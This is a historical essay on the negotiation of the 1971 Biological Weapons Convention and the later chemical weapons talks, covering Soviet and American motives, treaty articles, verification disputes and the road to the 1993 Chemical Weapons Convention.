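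The strategic arms talks are well documented, but their connection to the Soviet draft, CCD/325, was drawn in hindsight. Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon in April that the Soviets had turned from a position "with propaganda appeal" to serious negotiation, but he did not connect the change with the arms talks. Rogers may not have known of a connection, since Kissinger kept much of his private channel from the State Department. Kissinger would have known, but his own memorandum to Nixon about the Soviet draft does not mention one either. Détente also cannot explain why the Soviet Union spent 1970 attacking the British draft, since the arms talks were already under way.

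### The American renunciation

Because the United States had already given up biological weapons and toxins, the Soviet Union could sign a biological treaty without losing any bargaining power over the American arsenal. It would also gain a legal American commitment in place of a policy that a later president might reverse. On the American side, Rogers and Kissinger both told Nixon that a treaty would bind other countries to what the United States had already done.

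That is documentary evidence of American motives only. The explanation is an inference for the Soviet side, and it has two weaknesses. If the Americans had already disarmed, the Soviet Union did not need a treaty to eliminate American biological weapons. Nixon had also made his announcement sixteen months earlier, and Roshchin spent much of that time arguing for a joint treaty on chemical and biological weapons.

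Soviet leaders may not have believed the announcement. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American research since 1965. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year. It was therefore probably still running, or had only just stopped, when Roshchin presented CCD/325.

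A Soviet official who believed the message might have thought that a treaty without inspection would require neither side to give anything up. He would not have thought that the Americans had left him with little to lose. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception did not influence the later decision to violate the treaty. That leaves open whether the deception affected the Soviet negotiating position in March 1971.

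### Inspection and the Soviet weapons programme

The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors, and neither draft required it to admit them routinely. Kissinger told Nixon that neither draft provided for on-site verification, although the British one had left open the possibility of visits after a complaint. He thought effective inspection would be extraordinarily intrusive for both countries. Every American agency accepted complaints to the UN as adequate because biological weapons were of doubtful use. Iklé gave the Senate a similar justification in 1974 and warned against treating the treaty as a precedent for other weapons.

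The documents therefore show that a chemical treaty on American terms would have forced the Soviet government to change its policy on inspection, while a biological treaty would not. This helps to explain which treaty it was prepared to sign, but not why it changed its mind in March 1971, because the British draft had contained no routine inspections since July 1969.

Another interpretation is that the Soviet government wanted a weak treaty because it meant to keep its weapons. The Soviet biological programme had begun in 1928. Leitenberg, drawing on the history he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas in 2012, testified that the Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971. Zilinskas's paper for the National Defense University, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, dates the decision to some time between 1969 and 1971. If the earlier dates are right, some Soviet leaders could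 have been planning the expansion while their diplomats were drafting the ban.

This explanation depends almost entirely on hindsight. The Central Committee papers that Leitenberg describes date from 1986 to 1992. They confirm that the programme existed and that later leaders knew about it, but not what anyone intended in March 1971. If Leitenberg's date is right, the approval came about nine months after CCD/325, so the leaders who changed the negotiating position may not yet have decided to cheat.

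The terms of the draft do not show whether the Soviet Union was planning to cheat. A government planning to cheat would certainly have wanted to remove the ban on research and the Secretary-General's power to investigate. But the Soviet Union had objected to inspection for years in talks on other weapons, so it would probably have removed the power to investigate anyway. The joint treaty it gave up was just as weak. A government with a secret programme could also have kept it more safely by prolonging the deadlock, because it would then have had no treaty to violate. However, a ban might have discouraged other countries from competing with it.

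The Soviet Union most likely changed its position because it had failed to get a joint treaty by early 1971 and would give up little by accepting a biological one, since the United States was not asking for inspections. The Party Congress was a good occasion to announce the change. Hope that the United States would join the Geneva Protocol may have contributed to the decision, though the Soviet government went ahead when that hope faded. Secret plans for the weapons programme may also have made a weak treaty attractive, but this remains a suspicion until someone finds Soviet papers from the time.

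### The reaction of the non-aligned states

The Soviet bloc's change left the twelve non-aligned members without a superpower on their side. The UN official wrote that several of the non-aligned countries, with Mexico and Sweden among the leaders, were "quite disappointed and even irritated". So were some American allies, including Japan. They felt that the Soviet Union had suddenly withdrawn its support by making a concession to the Americans. British and American diplomats were elated, though concerned about the references to the Geneva Protocol.

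Mexico continued to argue for a joint treaty. Its delegation suggested that states could renounce biological weapons on their own, as the United States had done under Nixon, while the committee negotiated a ban on both biological and chemical weapons. This would have let states give up biological weapons while keeping the two linked in the negotiations. But such promises would have bound nobody, and the committee would still have faced the chemical weapons problem it had failed to solve in 1970.

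Most of the other delegations adjusted quickly. Egypt, which had opposed separation in 1969 and 1970, submitted amendments to CCD/325. The committee's annual report records a general consensus that "in the new situation" the committee could negotiate a biological treaty first. Its members set two conditions, that the treaty must not cast doubt on the Geneva Protocol and that work on chemical weapons must continue urgently. With both superpowers in favour of separation, the non-aligned states concentrated on making the promise of chemical negotiations as strong as possible.

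## How the treaty text was settled between April and December 1971

After the Soviet concession of March 1971, the Geneva committee had two draft treaties on biological weapons, one from Britain and one from the Soviet bloc. The committee's co-chairmen, Leonard and Roshchin, worked out a common text in private and presented it on 5 August. Other members spent the next seven weeks trying to restore what they thought was missing. Twelve states submitted a revised draft on 28 September, and the General Assembly approved it almost unchanged in December.

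### The American and Soviet talks

In April, while the superpowers were still bargaining, Britain tried to save the parts of its draft that it valued most. On 6 April its delegate, Henry Hainworth, agreed to consider the Soviet argument that a ban on possessing biological weapons would make a ban on using them unnecessary. But he asked the committee to keep the British provisions for investigating alleged attacks and helping the victims. Lord Lothian, a minister of state, argued on 22 April that automatic investigation would discourage states from making the weapons, since they could not hope to use them undetected. He was flexible about who should investigate. Zanders recounts that Lothian said Britain would not treat the role of the UN Secretary-General as a matter of principle. Some members had opposed a similar role for the Secretary-General in the treaty banning nuclear weapons from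 the sea-bed.

The talks were private, so the best evidence of what each superpower conceded is how the common text of August differs from the Soviet draft of March. The Soviet side gave way on tear gas, agreeing to leave out the two passages in its March draft that implied the Geneva Protocol covered the chemicals American forces were using in Vietnam.

The co-chairmen also tightened the main ban. Parties would promise not to "retain" biological agents or transfer them to anyone, and would have to destroy the agents as well as finished weapons. They replaced the Soviet wording on permitted agents with a test of peaceful "justification", which was close to the British wording of 1969.

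The United States accepted the Soviet draft as the framework. The Soviet bloc had already left out the main British provisions in March, and American negotiators did not get them back. They could have insisted, since no treaty could pass without American support. Sims (2001) writes in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC* that the talks "gutted" the British proposals, which is less accurate because the main provisions were already missing.

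The Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971) notes that the two versions submitted on 5 August differed only in their titles. The table traces the main provisions from the British drafts to the final treaty.

| Provision | British drafts, 1969 and 1970 | Soviet bloc draft, 30 March 1971 | Identical drafts, 5 August 1971 | Final treaty |
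|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Banned in all circumstances | No separate ban | No separate ban, but the preamble gave preventing use as an aim | No separate ban, but parties promise "never in any circumstances" to make or keep the weapons |
| Research | Banned if aimed at production | No provision | No provision | No provision |
| Investigation by the Secretary-General | Automatic when a victim complained of an attack | No provision | No provision | No provision |
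| Complaints to the Security Council | All complaints except those from victims of an attack | All complaints | All complaints | All complaints |
| Assistance to victims | Parties intended to help if the Council concluded that an attack had taken place | No provision | No provision | Parties must help on request if the Council decides that a violation has put a party in danger |
| Toxins | Added in 1970 | Included | Included | Included "whatever their origin or method of production" |
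| Deadline for destroying stocks | Three months | Three months | Left blank | Nine months |
| Promise on chemical weapons | Further talks in good faith, at first only on constraints on use | Talks in good faith on banning development, production and stockpiling | Same as in March | Parties affirm the goal of "effective prohibition" and continue talks aimed at "early agreement" |

### The changes of August and September

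According to Sims, no other Western government would co-sponsor the American draft in August. Hainworth told the committee on 10 August that the draft had "a less ambitious objective" than the British one. By 28 September Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands had agreed to sponsor a revised version, although the British ambassador said they had compromised as far as they could.

Britain did not get its explicit ban on use back into the text. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Five Hundred and Thirty-Second Meeting* (1971) reproduces the debate of 24 August, in which supporters of the ban made their case. The new treaty preserved states' obligations under the Geneva Protocol, and the Japanese delegate, Tanaka, worried that someone might read this as preserving their reservations to the Protocol too. He also worried that a state might quickly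 turn agents it held for peaceful purposes into weapons. If most members still opposed a ban on use, he suggested, states could withdraw their reservations when they joined the treaty.

The Soviet bloc replied that a state with no biological weapons had nothing to retaliate with, so the reservations would become meaningless. This was largely true of states that complied with the treaty, but it did not address Tanaka's point about peaceful stocks. As a partial remedy, Egypt suggested taking the phrase "never in any circumstances" from the British draft and applying it to making and keeping the weapons. Tuzmukhamedov interprets the phrase as giving up any right to respond in kind. The parties did not declare that the treaty also prohibited use until a review conference in 1996.

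The negotiators dropped Britain's proposed ban on research with less dispute. The annual report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, which records who proposed each amendment, does not mention any attempt to restore it. The final treaty bans development but does not define where research ends and development begins. The drafters also added "protective" to the list of permitted purposes, at the suggestion of Italy and the Netherlands. The American and Soviet delegates both said that the word covered ways of protecting people from biological agents and did not create a loophole in the ban.

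Sweden obtained the broad definition of toxins to prevent anyone from escaping the ban by synthesising a toxin instead of extracting it from a living organism. The United States had already given up synthetic toxins, so it had no reason to resist.

Britain had more success on assistance to victims. Argentina, Italy, Morocco, the Netherlands and Nigeria all supported the idea, although Nigeria asked what "appropriate" assistance meant. Britain answered that it meant mainly medical help and relief, and offered to make clear that the victim would have to ask for it. On 24 August Morocco proposed a new article that also covered accidental releases from military stocks. The final wording, in Article VII, applies to any party "exposed to danger as a result of violation of the Convention". Roshchin said this could include danger from the production of weapons as well as from an attack.

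Article VII takes effect only if the Security Council decides that a party is in danger. In the British draft, that decision would have followed a report by the Secretary-General. The negotiators restored the provision on assistance but not the investigation behind that report, and did not explain how the Council would establish the facts. Leonard observed that countries could send help before the Council decided, as they would in other emergencies. In practice, the article adds little to what willing governments could already do.

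The drafters also gave states nine months instead of three to destroy their stocks. Canada and Morocco wanted each party to notify the depositary governments when it had finished. Other parties could then have compared this formal statement with any later evidence, and no state would have had to admit inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union called on parties to give such notice but did not write it into the treaty. Sweden had advised the committee in March that burning, steam sterilisation or disinfectant could destroy biological agents, but that verifying the destruction would apparently require inspectors on site.

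### The veto problem in Article VI

Under Article VI, a party that finds another party in breach of the treaty may complain to the Security Council and submit its evidence. All parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions and so block an inquiry into itself or an ally. The British draft had avoided this problem only for complaints from victims of an attack.

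The permanent members maintain that they can veto a Security Council decision to investigate, although the UN Charter does not allow a veto on procedural matters and gathering facts might seem procedural. Their "chain of events" argument is that an investigation could be the first in a series of steps that ends with the Council taking action against a state.

Many delegations therefore wanted to separate the investigation from the political decision. On 29 July the Dutch delegate proposed that a body of experts or another international organ should first establish the facts. The complaining state could then decide whether to take the findings to the Council. Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Sweden had already supported such a separation, and Japan did so in August. Nigeria preferred the British procedure because it was automatic.

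Hainworth repeated Mulley's 1969 point that the victim of an attack would let investigators in. He added that their findings could also show that the attacker had broken the ban on making and keeping the weapons. He said accusations about production would usually rest on weaker evidence and might damage relations between states without settling anything.

Tanaka thought the treaty made an impartial inquiry more necessary. States that had reserved the right to retaliate would lose whatever deterrent that right provided, and the prospect that an inquiry would expose a violator could partly replace it. The argument was strong because it applied even to governments that thought biological weapons had little military value.

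On 10 August, Hungary, Mongolia and Poland made a more limited proposal for the Soviet bloc, a resolution in which the Security Council would declare itself ready to consider complaints immediately and to take the necessary measures to investigate them. Tanaka welcomed it as a step in the right direction, but a permanent member could still have used its veto when a complaint arrived.

The supporters of a separate inquiry did not agree on a single text. Britain and Nigeria wanted to use the Secretary-General, while the Netherlands left open which organ would conduct the inquiry. On 17 August, eleven non-aligned members submitted joint amendments that suggested only that parties could also consult one another through "appropriate international procedures" within the UN, with no change to Article VI. Egypt had warned in June that some states were on such bad terms that they could not be expected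 to consult directly. The co-chairmen accepted the addition, which became part of Article V, but it gave nobody the power to investigate.

Alva Myrdal of Sweden led another attempt at the General Assembly that autumn. Under her version, the Council would have first considered a complaint in a procedural stage without a veto, and permanent members could have used the veto only later. Sims calls this a mild amendment that was fully consistent with the Charter, but it failed. No state had used the complaint procedure by 2001, when Sims was writing, which he finds unsurprising because any permanent member could stop a complaint at the outset.

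A fact-finding stage without a veto would have made it easier to expose an attack. It would have done much less to uncover a secret factory, because investigators would still have needed access to the accused state's territory. The Soviet weapons programme, the most serious known violation of the treaty, involved secret factories.

### How Article IX was strengthened

The non-aligned members put most of their joint effort into chemical weapons. In the August text, each party promised to "conduct negotiations in good faith" on a chemical ban, almost exactly as the Soviet bloc had proposed in March. The promise already had some political value in Washington. In *Ban on Biological Weapons*, Muskie (1971), who chaired the Senate's arms control subcommittee, drew the Senate's attention to it on 6 August and said he hoped the treaty would be a first step towards eliminating chemical weapons.

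The eleven non-aligned states wanted a stronger commitment. Their amendment required each party to accept "the principle of complete prohibition of chemical weapons" and continue negotiations "with a view to reaching early agreement". In the final Article IX, each party instead "affirms the recognized objective of effective prohibition" and, to that end, continues negotiations aimed at early agreement. The eleven thus secured a stated goal and a reference to urgency, but the negotiators replaced "principle" with "objective" and "complete" with "effective".

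These substitutions weakened the amendment. A government that had accepted complete prohibition in principle would have found it hard to argue later that some chemical weapons should remain legal. The word "effective" also suited the United States. Nixon had told the committee in February that a chemical treaty would have no sound basis unless countries could be sure that other parties no longer had the weapons. An American negotiator could therefore argue that a ban without reliable verification was not effective. Japan sympathised with the non-aligned amendment but shared the American concern and asked for wording that reflected the importance of verification.

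Article IX obliges parties to keep negotiating in good faith towards an early agreement to ban the development, production and stockpiling of chemical weapons, to destroy existing stocks, and to cover equipment designed for making or using them. It does not oblige them to reach agreement. It sets no deadline, lets states keep making chemical weapons during the talks, and does not make the biological ban depend on progress. Under Article XII, the first review conference would examine progress in the talks. A party could in theory complain to the Security Council that another was negotiating in bad faith, but bad faith would be hard to prove and a permanent member could veto any action.

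The British government described the article in equally modest terms. On 29 November, the minister Kershaw told the Commons that parties would affirm the objective and continue negotiating, and that the talks would resume in the New Year (Hansard, 1971).

The eleven also replaced the sponsors' claim in the preamble that the treaty would make a chemical ban easier to reach. The final preamble describes the treaty only as "a first possible step" and states the parties' determination to continue negotiating. This was more honest, since nobody could yet know whether the treaty would help.

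Mexico's delegate, Alfonso García Robles, complained on 24 August that the case for separation kept changing. The committee had first heard that biological weapons had little military importance, and later that they could wipe out humanity. Verification was also no easier for biological weapons than for chemical ones. He said Mexico would accept a biological treaty as an experiment, but only if it was tied to a chemical ban by more than promises.

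García Robles therefore proposed an additional article under which parties would stop developing, producing and stockpiling the most toxic chemical agents, such as nerve gases, which had no peaceful use, until governments agreed on a chemical treaty. Experts could draw up a short list of these agents immediately and extend it later. He argued that a system of control good enough for a complete ban on biological weapons must also be adequate for a freeze on these chemicals.

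The co-chairmen left the article out, although the proposal was reasonable. The usual American objection to an unverified chemical ban applied less strongly to a freeze, because the United States would have kept its existing weapons and could still have retaliated. It had already stopped making nerve agents, so a freeze would have changed little at first, although it would have ruled out newer weapons. A freeze would also have answered the fear that a biological treaty would remove the pressure on governments to deal with chemical weapons, because they would already have accepted a real limit on them.

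### The General Assembly

On 28 September, the day the revised draft appeared, the twelve non-aligned members submitted a memorandum on the elements of a chemical treaty. They raised the subject again in November, when the General Assembly's disarmament committee debated the biological treaty.

By then the text had support from both superpowers and many of their allies. More than forty states eventually sponsored the resolution commending it, but Argentina was the only one of the twelve to do so. The other eleven did not oppose the treaty, and the committee approved it by acclamation on 8 December. According to the UN General Assembly report on the debate, the committee also accepted Morocco's suggestion to name Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States as the depositary governments, filling a blank in the text.

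The Assembly could have amended the biological treaty or sent it back for more work, and Sims cites a recent precedent for each. In 1968 the Assembly had added wording proposed by Chile and Nigeria to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1969 it had sent the sea-bed treaty back to Geneva for more work. Six countries, including India, Mexico and Sweden, offered amendments to the biological treaty in 1971, but they withdrew all of them.

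The non-aligned states obtained some concessions outside the treaty. They had wanted the preamble to say that governments should spend a substantial part of the money saved by disarmament on economic development. The sponsors instead put a softer version of this into the Assembly's resolution. Two rival resolutions on future chemical talks were also merged. The superpowers and their allies had asked the Geneva committee to take the twelve's memorandum into account, while the non-aligned states had wanted the committee to be guided by it.

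Mexico turned its proposed freeze into a separate resolution, which urged states to stop adding to their most lethal chemical agents. The disarmament committee approved it by 96 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The Soviet Union voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and most of the other Western states that had sponsored the treaty in Geneva abstained. The Soviet Union risked little by voting for it, since the resolution was not binding and created no means of checking compliance. The American abstention suggests that Washington did not want to promise even a temporary freeze.

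The full Assembly approved the biological treaty on 16 December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. Four more delegations later said they had meant to vote in favour. The treaty would take effect once 22 governments, including the three depositaries, had ratified it.

### Whether speed weakened the treaty

Sims blames the treaty's weaknesses largely on American haste. He argues that Nixon, and especially Kissinger, wanted "almost any" biological treaty finished quickly, to clear the way for the last stage of the strategic arms talks. Those talks produced an agreement in May 1972, a month after the biological treaty opened for signature. If Sims is right, the United States gave up useful provisions to avoid a dispute with the Soviet Union that might have complicated the more important arms talks.

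The dates fit Sims's account but do not establish the motive, and he writes only that this "seems" to have been the reason. American officials would probably have accepted a weak treaty even without the arms talks, because every American agency had already accepted complaints to the UN as adequate and the United States had given up its own biological weapons. Haste may have made officials less willing to argue over details, but it was probably not the main reason they accepted the Soviet framework.

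A longer negotiation would almost certainly not have produced routine inspection. Zanders describes Soviet opposition to intrusive verification and a Western belief that a biological ban was largely unverifiable, so neither side was pressing for it. Such positions could remain firm for years. In August, García Robles complained that the committee's talks on underground nuclear tests were in essentially the same impasse as in 1962. The United States still insisted on on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union still accepted only national means of detection.

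Tuzmukhamedov points out that other treaties of the period did provide for verification. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the Latin American treaty against nuclear weapons set up its own agency. But those systems mainly inspected countries without nuclear weapons, so they are poor evidence that the Soviet Union would have opened its own laboratories to inspectors.

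This defence does not cover everything the negotiators left out. A duty to report the destruction of stocks, an explicit ban on use and an investigation on the victim's territory would not have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors. The co-chairmen were also willing to change the text when enough members pressed them. In the seven weeks after 5 August, they accepted the article on assistance, the broader definition of toxins and a stronger promise on chemical weapons. Another session in Geneva might well have added the duty to report destruction, which both superpowers already supported in their statements.

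The veto would have been harder to change. Since 1970, the Soviet bloc had wanted every complaint to go to the Security Council, and the United States had accepted this. Britain argued for an independent inquiry but sponsored the treaty without one. Sims is probably right that the negotiators stopped too early, but the improvements they could have won were modest, and none would have revealed a hidden weapons programme.

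## What happened to the chemical weapons talks after 1972

Negotiators took less than four years to turn Britain's working paper of August 1968 into a signed biological treaty. Governments signed the CWC in January 1993, almost 21 years after the BWC, and it entered into force in April 1997. Critics of separation had correctly predicted a long delay, but this does not prove that separation caused it, because the obstacles to a chemical ban might have held up a joint treaty for just as long.

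Most of the earlier dates below come from *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), which was written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and traces the talks up to the start of 1990. The last three dates come from *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* (Walker, 2022).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1972 | The Soviet bloc presented a draft chemical treaty modelled on the BWC |
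| 1974 | Japan presented a draft that would have banned chemicals in stages |
| 1976 | Britain presented a draft, and the United States and the Soviet Union began talks of their own |
| 1980 | The American and Soviet talks stopped, and the Geneva committee set up a working group |
| 1984 | The United States presented a draft, and the committee began work on a joint text |
| August 1987 | The Soviet Union accepted inspections on demand |
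| December 1987 | The United States resumed making chemical weapons |
| June 1990 | The superpowers signed an accord to cut their stocks |
| September 1992 | The Geneva negotiators agreed on a text |
| January 1993 | The CWC opened for signature in Paris |
| 29 April 1997 | The CWC entered into force |

### The drafts of the 1970s

In 1972 the Soviet bloc proposed a draft treaty that applied the Biological Weapons Convention's ban and complaints procedure to chemical weapons. Most Western governments rejected it because it lacked international verification, the same reason they had rejected a joint treaty on biological and chemical weapons.

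Japan's 1974 draft set a complete ban as the goal but let parties exempt some chemicals until they had agreed on how to verify the ban on them. Britain's 1976 draft included on-site inspections and a committee of the parties to oversee the destruction of stocks, but did not clearly define a chemical weapon.

These efforts achieved little. Bernauer writes that before 1979 governments did not pursue the subject systematically or with enough determination, and he doubts whether their discussions counted as negotiations. The Geneva committee had no working group on chemical weapons until March 1980. This slow progress is the best evidence for the critics of separation, since the parties to the BWC had promised in Article IX to work towards an "early agreement" on chemical weapons.

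Negotiators spent part of the 1970s debating whether to divide the subject again. Some Western governments wanted to begin with the most poisonous agents, or with a halt to production, because they doubted that anyone could verify a complete ban. Many other countries feared that a partial ban would postpone a full one indefinitely, or that armies would turn to the chemicals left out. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union told the committee that the treaty should cover all chemical weapons, which largely ended the debate. Under a joint treaty on biological and chemical weapons, negotiators would still have had to decide which chemicals to ban, and the biological ban would have been delayed until they did.

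The dispute over tear gas and herbicides helped to prevent agreement on a definition of chemical weapons throughout the 1970s. Governments settled it only at the end of the negotiations. In 1992 the chairman of the chemical weapons committee in the Conference on Disarmament, as the Geneva body was by then called, listed the provisions they had agreed. Parties would not use riot control agents as a method of warfare, and the preamble would recognise the prohibition on using herbicides in this way.

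### Binary weapons and the debate in Washington

The American government began to review its position on chemical weapons in 1972, soon after the BWC opened for signature. According to State Department summaries, Nixon asked for a study of verification, and a senior Pentagon official advised Laird to support a ban on production and transfer. In *Department of State Comments on NSSM–157*, Irwin agreed and noted that Laird wanted an initiative as soon as possible. Laird had separated biological from chemical weapons partly to protect the chemical stockpile, but he was apparently willing to stop adding to it.

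By late 1973 the Pentagon had turned against the idea, because the Army was close to producing binary weapons. A binary shell holds two less toxic chemicals that mix in flight to form a nerve agent, so it is safer to store and move than an ordinary gas shell. In a reply published by the U.S. State Department, the Pentagon's Robert Hill called the new weapons a "quantum jump forward" and repeated the objections about verification and reliance on nuclear weapons. Rush told Kissinger in *NSSM 157 (Review of United States Position on Chemical Weapons Prohibition)* that the agencies were divided mainly over whether to keep the binary option.

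In public the United States emphasised verification. A 1974 staff paper for the National Security Council restated the official position that meaningful negotiations could not begin until governments had worked out reasonable verification. But the same paper accepted that no limits on chemical weapons could be reliably verified, and Elliott and Sonnenfeldt told Kissinger the same thing in *Chemical Weapons*, before a meeting in January 1975. A government that held both views could put off a treaty indefinitely. Bernauer is also sceptical of the emphasis on verification, because armed forces thought chemical weapons useful and were reluctant to give them up.

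Congress delayed the binary programme longer than the diplomats did. In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 218 to 186 to cut $5.8 million for a binary production plant. Congress did not fund production until 1985, and the Army began final assembly of the shells in December 1987, ending a pause in production that had lasted since 1969.

By then, supporters of the binary programme were citing alleged Soviet violations of the BWC as a reason to build new chemical weapons. They also said that the United States needed a modern deterrent and that new weapons would push the Soviet Union to accept inspections. Nobody could check the alleged violations, so the weakness of the biological treaty did some harm to the chemical talks. Bernauer found that the binary programme had only a limited effect on the negotiations in Geneva, so the harm was probably small.

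American generals would have valued gas just as much if the negotiations had stayed joint. They would have opposed a joint treaty for the same reasons, and their opposition would have delayed the biological ban as well. If governments had somehow concluded a joint treaty by the mid-1970s, though, it would have stopped the binary programme before production began.

### Inspection

The American and Soviet talks of 1976 to 1980 settled more than the multilateral talks had. The two governments agreed that parties should declare their stocks and production plants, and should destroy the plants or convert them to permitted uses within ten years. They also agreed that a party could ask to inspect a site in another country, but the Soviet Union insisted that the host country could refuse. The talks ended in 1980 as relations between the superpowers worsened. A joint treaty still under negotiation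 would have broken down too, but the BWC had been in force since 1975.

In 1982 the Soviet Union accepted regular international inspection of the destruction of stocks, and two years later it agreed that inspectors could be present continuously. That left the harder problem of undeclared weapons and factories. The proposed remedy was challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site that another party found suspicious.

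The American draft of April 1984 went furthest on inspections. A party could demand access to any government or military site on 48 hours' notice, and the other side could not refuse. Owners of private sites could refuse, because the Fourth Amendment to the American constitution forbids unreasonable searches. This favoured countries with large private industries, so in 1986 the United States extended the access requirement to private plants that supplied a government. Requests would have passed through a panel of five countries, including both superpowers.

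In 1986 Britain suggested a compromise under which a challenged state could offer alternatives to full access, such as letting inspectors observe a building from outside or take samples around it. The Soviet Union admitted in March 1987 that it possessed chemical weapons. In August its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal, and his government later accepted the stricter American version, which allowed no alternatives to full access. In October it showed some of its chemical weapons to foreign diplomats at its Shikhany base. Bernauer attributes the shift in the Soviet position mainly to political changes inside the Soviet bloc.

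Western governments then became more cautious. They worried that inspectors would learn commercial secrets, and Bernauer thinks this was one reason the talks slowed down in 1989. Britain tested how much inspectors could see without learning secrets. CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists British reports on practice challenge inspections at government sites in 1990 and at civil chemical plants in 1991.

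Of the disputes that delayed a chemical weapons ban, the one over inspections would most clearly have delayed a biological weapons ban too if a single treaty had covered both. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, writes that the Soviet Union would not consider on-site verification until 1986 and 1987, when it accepted inspections in agreements on other weapons. If the United States had kept demanding inspections for chemical weapons, the two governments could not have signed a joint treaty until then.

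### Iraq's use of gas

Iraq began using chemical weapons on a large scale against Iranian troops in 1984. That year UN investigators confirmed the use of mustard gas and a nerve agent, probably tabun, but did not name the attacker. Later inquiries pointed to Iraq. In March 1988 chemical weapons killed Kurdish civilians at Halabja, and that August the Security Council finally threatened action against any further use.

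The war made a treaty both more urgent and harder to negotiate. At a conference in Paris in January 1989, every participating state supported a complete ban. But the weak response to Iraq's use of gas also gave its neighbours a reason to want chemical weapons. By then governments and journalists were alleging that 10 to 20 countries had them besides the two superpowers, though Bernauer warns that most of these claims were unverified. Some Arab states said they might not join a chemical treaty while Israel had nuclear weapons.

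The spread of chemical weapons in the 1980s partly bears out Egypt's warning that delay would make a ban harder to reach. Whether an earlier ban would have stopped Iraq is less clear. Iraq was a party to the Geneva Protocol, which already prohibited it from attacking Iran with gas unless Iran had used gas first. A ban on possession would have given Iraq's suppliers a clearer reason to refuse to sell it chemicals. But without inspectors, Iraq might have hidden its production, and Leitenberg counts half a dozen or more countries that decided to develop biological weapons after 1972 despite the BWC.

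### The final bargains

After 1987 the superpowers argued mostly about how to disarm safely. President George H. W. Bush proposed in September 1989 that each country keep 2 per cent of its stocks until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined the treaty. His officials also considered asking for the right to keep making binary weapons after the treaty took effect. France had made a similar proposal in 1987, to allow each party a "security stockpile" of up to 2,000 tons during the ten years of destruction. It withdrew the idea in 1988 after almost every other delegation objected.

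The Americans dropped their demand for continued production in February 1990. That June, Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed an accord to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. In May 1991 Bush promised that the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation once the treaty was in force, provided the Soviet Union had joined. This removed the old problem of reservations to the Geneva Protocol. Walker, who worked on the subject for the Foreign Office at the time, attributes the result partly to the end of the Cold War.

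*The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention* (Robinson and Meselson, 1993) reports that the treaty received 125 signatures in its first three days. It took effect four years later because 65 states had to ratify it first. In the meantime, a commission finished some details and built up the new Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The BWC had taken effect in three years, but it had no inspectorate to set up.

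### Whether the BWC helped or hindered

The preamble to the CWC cites the goal set in Article IX, but there is little sign that the article drove the talks. Rush argued for a ban on production in *A Proposed Initiative on Chemical Weapons Limitations* in November 1973, and suggested reminding other governments of what the United States had said at two summits, at the UN and in Geneva. He did not mention Article IX, though the BWC was not yet in force. After 1975, other governments could cite the article in their complaints, including at the review conferences in 1980 and 1986. But the main concessions resulted from political change in Moscow and decisions in Washington.

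The BWC's wording was more useful. Its ban depends on what an agent is for, so it also covers agents that nobody has yet discovered. The CWC defines chemical weapons similarly, and Walker counts this among the negotiators' key achievements. The CWC also lists particular chemicals, but only so that inspectors know what to check. A joint treaty could also have used this kind of definition, since Britain had proposed it for biological weapons in 1969.

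The BWC hindered the chemical weapons talks as a model for verification. The Soviet bloc copied its weak complaints procedure in 1972, and Western governments spent the next 15 years arguing for something better. Rush called the BWC's measures "minimal" and wanted stronger ones for chemical weapons, though far less detailed than those in the nuclear arms agreements.

Critics in 1970 had also feared that a biological treaty would reduce the pressure for a chemical one. The American review of 1972 and the votes in Congress suggest that some pressure remained. The Soviet government also kept pressing for talks, both publicly and privately. It could not force the United States to agree, but it could not do so in 1970 either, when it was still holding up the biological treaty. American officials did not consider that treaty a high priority, so they would have made few concessions to get it.

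### Three alternatives to separation

A joint treaty on biological and chemical weapons was not impossible in the 1970s. In a September 1973 memorandum, *Department's Position on NSSM 157*, the State Department lawyer Aldrich recommended a total ban on chemical stocks "regardless of its verifiability". He thought that the United States could barely use the stocks it had, and that in the confusion of battle either side might start a chemical war by wrongly believing the other had used gas first. If neither side had any gas, an attacker could not claim to be retaliating.

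But the Pentagon disagreed, and no president adopted the idea. A joint treaty on these terms would also have been as weak as the BWC. The Soviet Union violated the BWC and kept making chemical weapons until 1987, so it would probably have broken a joint treaty too. Governments might then have found it very hard to add inspections. In *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group*, Mathews reviews their failed attempt to add inspections to the BWC.

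If the Soviet Union had kept insisting on a joint treaty and the United States had kept insisting on inspections, the most likely outcome is that there would have been no treaty on either weapon until about 1993. Biological weapons would have remained legal to make and store for two more decades. The United States had already given them up, but only as a matter of policy, which a later government could reverse, just as the country later resumed making chemical weapons after a pause. It might still not have returned to biological weapons, since its officials saw little use for them.

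The ban did not stop the Soviet programme either. But when a defector revealed the programme in 1989, British and American leaders could challenge it as a breach of a treaty. Without the BWC, they would have been objecting to a legal activity.

Separating the negotiations may have left biological weapons with weaker checks. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has regular inspections of the chemical industry and challenge inspections at short notice, while the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has neither. If the two weapons had still been negotiated together, a joint treaty in 1993 might have applied the same checks to biological weapons. Leitenberg notes that interest in verifying the BWC grew once governments had signed the CWC.

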